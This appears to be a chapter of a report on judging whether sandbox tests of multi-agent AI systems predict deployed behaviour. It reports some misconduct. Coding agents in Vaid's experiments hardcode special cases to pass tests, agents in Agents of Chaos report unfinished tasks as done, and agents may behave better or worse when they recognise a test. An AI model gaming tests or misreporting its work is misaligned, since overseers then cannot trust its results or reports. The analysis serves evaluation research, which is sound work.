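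### Grading the step from a test to a claim

Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a procedure for deciding how far a test result carries over. The tester writes down the claim about the deployed system and lists everything that must be true for the claim to hold. The tester then grades the evidence for each item as absent, weak, moderate or strong, and the claim as a whole gets the lowest grade on the list.

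Suppose agents complete nearly all their tasks on copies of websites and tools. The tester has recorded every action and can repeat the test at will, so the evidence is strong on both recording and repeatability. The claim that these agents are safe to use with real accounts also requires evidence that permission limits will hold on those accounts. Without that evidence, the claim gets the grade "absent", however many tasks the agents have completed. The test still supports the narrower claim that the agents can do these tasks in the sandbox.

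This rule stops a tester from making up for one weakness with more of something else. For example, a thousand more runs with the wrong mix of agents do not raise the grade. However, the rule gives no probability of failure, and its result depends on who draws up the list. Singh and colleagues ask for a reason for every item and forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient.

They sort the assumptions behind a claim into six groups: how closely the sandbox matches the real system, which situations the test covered, what the tester could observe, how well the sandbox contained harm, why the result should extend to the target setting, and who reviews the records. Their framework deals mostly with robots, vehicles and industrial plants. For groups of software agents, five conditions belong on almost every list.

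### The same models and prompts

A tester can check this condition by recording the exact model version, instructions, memory system and tools, comparing them with the product's, and repeating the test after every change. Singh and colleagues warn that online services and default settings change over time, so a result can become outdated even if the test hasn't changed.

The conflict between three agents that rewrote the same software shows how little may carry over from one model to another. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's experiment, reports 120 runs per model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, so its true rate in this setup very probably lies between 94% and 99.5%. That estimate is precise, but it is no use to an operator whose agents run on Sonnet 4.6, which usually failed to reach a truce.

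The evidence on prompts is mixed. In the routing games, changing the format of the agents' memory changed the outcome completely, whereas in Project Swap, instructions mattered less than the model. In Project Deal, some employees told their agents to negotiate aggressively. These agents did not pay less when buying, and they sold for more almost entirely because they asked for more. But the employees chose their own style, and with only 69 of them, a moderate effect could have gone undetected. Their requests also concerned manner more than substance. For example, one employee asked his agent to negotiate in the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Users of a real product also write their own instructions, so a test should use a sample of those instead of a single prompt written by the tester.

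### A similar mix of agents

A platform's operator can count the agents that use it and, if their owners declare it, record which models they run on. A tester can then try a range of agent mixes close to the current one. If the outcome barely changes, small errors in the count do not matter, but if it changes sharply, each result holds only for the mix that produced it.

Results for single models are a poor guide to how mixtures of models behave, as in Lee's pricing markets and the minority game. The type of agent can also change what a failure looks like. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of trading program and tested them on hourly cryptocurrency prices. Programs that followed the herd produced the most frequent but shortest periods of market stress, while manipulators produced the fewest but longest. An operator who sets alarms for frequent, short disturbances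 could be slow to react to a manipulator. The study is a pilot and covers only three cryptocurrencies.

A developer can't easily check this condition alone, because it knows its own agents but not its competitors'. If it tests copies of its agent only against each other, it in effect assumes that nobody else will enter the market.

### The right rules and capacity

To check the rules of a simulation, a tester can feed it the recorded demand from a past week and see whether it produces the recorded delays or prices. The check is more convincing if the tester did not use that week to build the simulation. The week should include a busy period, because a simulation that is accurate for a server or road at half load may be inaccurate when the server or road is nearly full.

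Small differences in the rules can matter a lot, as the scoring did in the capacity game. Rules may also explain why a programmer's test had such different results from Vaid's experiments on cheating. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, gave agents a small shop program in which two tests implied a tax rate of 15% and a third expected a result that fitted no single rate. An agent that left the tests unchanged could pass only by writing a special case for that one input. In some runs, the program already contained a similar special case with a note that someone had approved it.

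None of Mawer's 200 runs, with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, ended in such a cheat, whereas nearly all agents in Vaid's teams cheated once they had seen an accepted cheat. Mawer attributes the difference to what a system rewards, since Vaid's teams had been told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. This is plausible, because the same statement also made Vaid's lone agents cheat more. But the studies also used different models, so running GPT-5.6-luna, Vaid's main model, on Mawer's software would help separate the two explanations.

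Mawer's result is also narrow, because all 200 runs used the same faulty test. No agent cheated in those runs, so the true rate of cheating for this piece of software is probably below 1.5%. The agents didn't improve the software either. In 80 runs, the code they were working on contained the old special case, and no agent removed it.

### Time to adapt

A test should keep running for some time after its outcome stops changing. It also helps to start it from several states, such as high prices in one run and low prices in another. If the runs still differ at the end, either the result depends on the starting point or the runs need more time. Short runs would have been misleading in both the simulated town and the pricing markets with DeepSeek sellers.

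Agents with a lasting memory keep changing after the test ends. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agents could rewrite their own memory and instructions, so an agent tested on the first day may be quite different two weeks later. An operator could regularly copy the deployed agents, with their current memories, into a sandbox and repeat the test there.

Owners also adapt, sometimes for the better. One agent in *Agents of Chaos* was told to check its email and respond when appropriate, but it answered the same messages repeatedly, and its owner had to refine the instruction over several days. Scheduled tasks often failed to run until an update to OpenClaw on 10 February. A test on the first day would have counted both faults, although people fixed them within the trial.

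People also need time to learn how to exploit agents. Project Deal lasted a week and its participants were colleagues, so they had little chance to learn this. Anthropic expects that companies may start to design their offers to catch the attention of AI agents, as they already do with people, but a short trial among volunteers can't measure this.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that believes it is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, or take risks because it expects no real harm. Either way, the result would not carry over. An agent can recognize a sandbox from invented company names, suspiciously round numbers or the lack of any history before the first round.

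A tester can check for this by running pairs of scenarios that differ only in such clues and seeing whether behaviour changes. The tester can also build scenarios from records of real use, with names and other personal details replaced. After release, the operator can compare the agents' behaviour in the sandbox with their behaviour in matching situations in the logs. A difference would show that the sandbox result does not apply, though the cause might be a failure of one of the other conditions rather than the agents recognising the test.

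Project Deal ran its real market alongside three others with the same people and goods, and people exchanged the goods only after all trading had ended. If nothing in the agents' instructions reveals which market counts, their behaviour cannot depend on it. In that case, the study markets are a fair guide to the real one. But the agents may still treat all four as a test, so the results may not carry over to a permanent market with strangers.

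We lack direct evidence on this condition for groups of agents. Researchers have compared models, prompts and rules, but not how a group behaves when it believes a run is a test and when it believes the run is real. Anthropic says more generally that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real settings with many other agents. A claim that depends on this condition would therefore currently get a low grade on Singh and colleagues' scale.

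### Sealed and permeable economies

Even a sandbox that meets all five conditions is closed to the outside world, unlike a deployed market. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "sandbox economy" for any set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade, including markets in real use. They call such an economy permeable if it and the human economy can affect each other, and impermeable if it is sealed off. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless someone designs it differently.

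A sealed test can measure how often prices crash among the agents, but not how much a crash would cost people outside or how agents would react when their owners panic and withdraw money. In a permeable market, new agents can enter at any time, so the mix of agents tested may be out of date within days. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 flash crash as an example of what could spread from an agent economy to the human one.

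Project Deal was partly permeable. Real money and goods crossed the boundary, but only invited employees could take part, and no agent started with more than $100. These limits kept the possible damage small and the market similar to the three copies that ran alongside it.

An operator can also make the deployed market more like the one in the test, for example by limiting who may enter or how much an agent may spend. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate currency for agents as a partial barrier. But they note that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because the agents have to buy things that people want, and that no single company decides how permeable the whole economy is. A platform may cap its own agents' spending and still suffer from a crash on another platform where the same agents trade.

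### Possibility, comparison and frequency

How much of this matters depends on whether the tester wants to claim that a certain failure can happen, that one design does better than another, or how often a failure will occur once the system is deployed.

The claim that a failure is possible needs the least evidence, because one run that shows it is enough if the deployed agents could get into the same situation. *Agents of Chaos* and a single swarm simulation both support claims of this kind. A failure that depends on access the deployed agents do not have is not evidence about them. It is far harder to support the claim that a failure is impossible, because a search can miss a weakness and a proof covers only agents that meet its assumptions.

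Comparing two designs requires repeated, independent runs of both under the same conditions. The simulation need not be perfectly realistic, because an error that affects both designs equally doesn't change their order. If a simulated market doubles every loss, for example, the better rule still produces smaller losses. But an error that affects one design more than the other can change the order, just as longer search results changed the ranking of models in Magentic Marketplace. Singh and colleagues describe a check for this in robotics, in which researchers run several control programs both in simulation and on real robots and compare the rankings. For agents, a tester could compare a few designs in a small real trial and in the re-runs. If the rankings agree, the re-runs are a reasonable way to choose between other similar designs.

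A comparison between individual agents may not hold for whole markets. Project Deal assigned models at random within a market, so it gives a fair estimate of what one person gains from a better agent while others keep theirs. Testing what happens if everybody upgrades requires comparing whole markets, and Project Deal had only two markets of each kind.

Frequency requires knowledge that no sandbox contains, namely how often each situation arises in use.

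failure rate in use = sum over all situations of (share of use × failure rate in that situation)

Suppose courier agents overload a loading bay on 30% of busy mornings and 1% of quiet ones. The bay is then overloaded on 2.45% of all mornings if 5% are busy, and on 12.6% if 40% are busy. A sandbox can supply the overload rates for busy and quiet mornings, but the share of busy mornings has to come from records of the real bay. If a tester simulates equal numbers of busy and quiet mornings, the average is 15.5%, which matches the bay's overall rate only if half of its mornings are busy.

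| Kind of test | Possibility | Comparison | Frequency in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case theory | yes, and it can exclude larger losses | of worst cases only | no |
| Estimates from data | yes, if the estimated optimum is right | yes, if the model predicts the effect of a change | for the period and place measured |
| Congestion experiments, simulated markets, collusion tests | yes | yes, with enough independent runs | only with shares from real use |
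| Adversarial agents | yes | yes, with equal search budgets | no, since nobody knows how often attackers will come |
| Swarm simulations | yes, from one run | yes, but often with too few runs | no |
| Re-runs of a real market | yes | yes, for people like the participants | for that market only |
| Live trials | yes | yes, with random assignment | for similar users, if the trial is long enough |

### What deployment logs would add

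Logs from a system in use supply the missing shares. They also show the real mix of agents and how it changes, and can reveal failures too rare to find in a sandbox. To conclude with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 independent runs without one. At that rate, a platform with a million trades a month would have about 100 failures a month, although many may share a single cause.

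The records have to cover what the agents did and what happened to the system, not only what the agents reported. In *Agents of Chaos*, an operator who relied on the agents' messages would have counted several unfinished tasks as done. Complaints are just as unreliable, because the Project Deal survey suggests that people with weaker agents do not notice that they are getting worse prices and so would not complain. An operator can find this loss only by comparing prices for similar goods across models.

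People cannot read all of this material. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even for non-technical employees, reading everything their agents produced would take half the working week. An operator therefore needs automatic measures, such as the number of overloads or the gap between prices and costs, and should also have people read a random sample. If people read only the cases that raised alarms, they would miss any failure that the measures do not cover.

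Published incidents can show that a failure is possible, but they can't replace logs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* gives monthly updates on cases of the company's models affecting others. Such a list includes only the failures that somebody found, and readers can't calculate a failure rate from it without knowing the total number of runs. A rising count may mean that agents have become less safe, that people are using them more, or that the company has started looking harder for failures.

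Logs also provide weak evidence of cause and effect. If prices rise in the month after a new model arrives, the model may be the cause, or demand may have grown. The operator can find out by introducing the model in only some markets, chosen at random. It should assign whole markets, such as cities or product categories, because an agent with the new model also changes the results of the agents it trades with. Each market then counts as one observation, like a run of a simulation. With three cities in each group, every city in one group would have higher prices than every city in the other one time in ten by chance alone.
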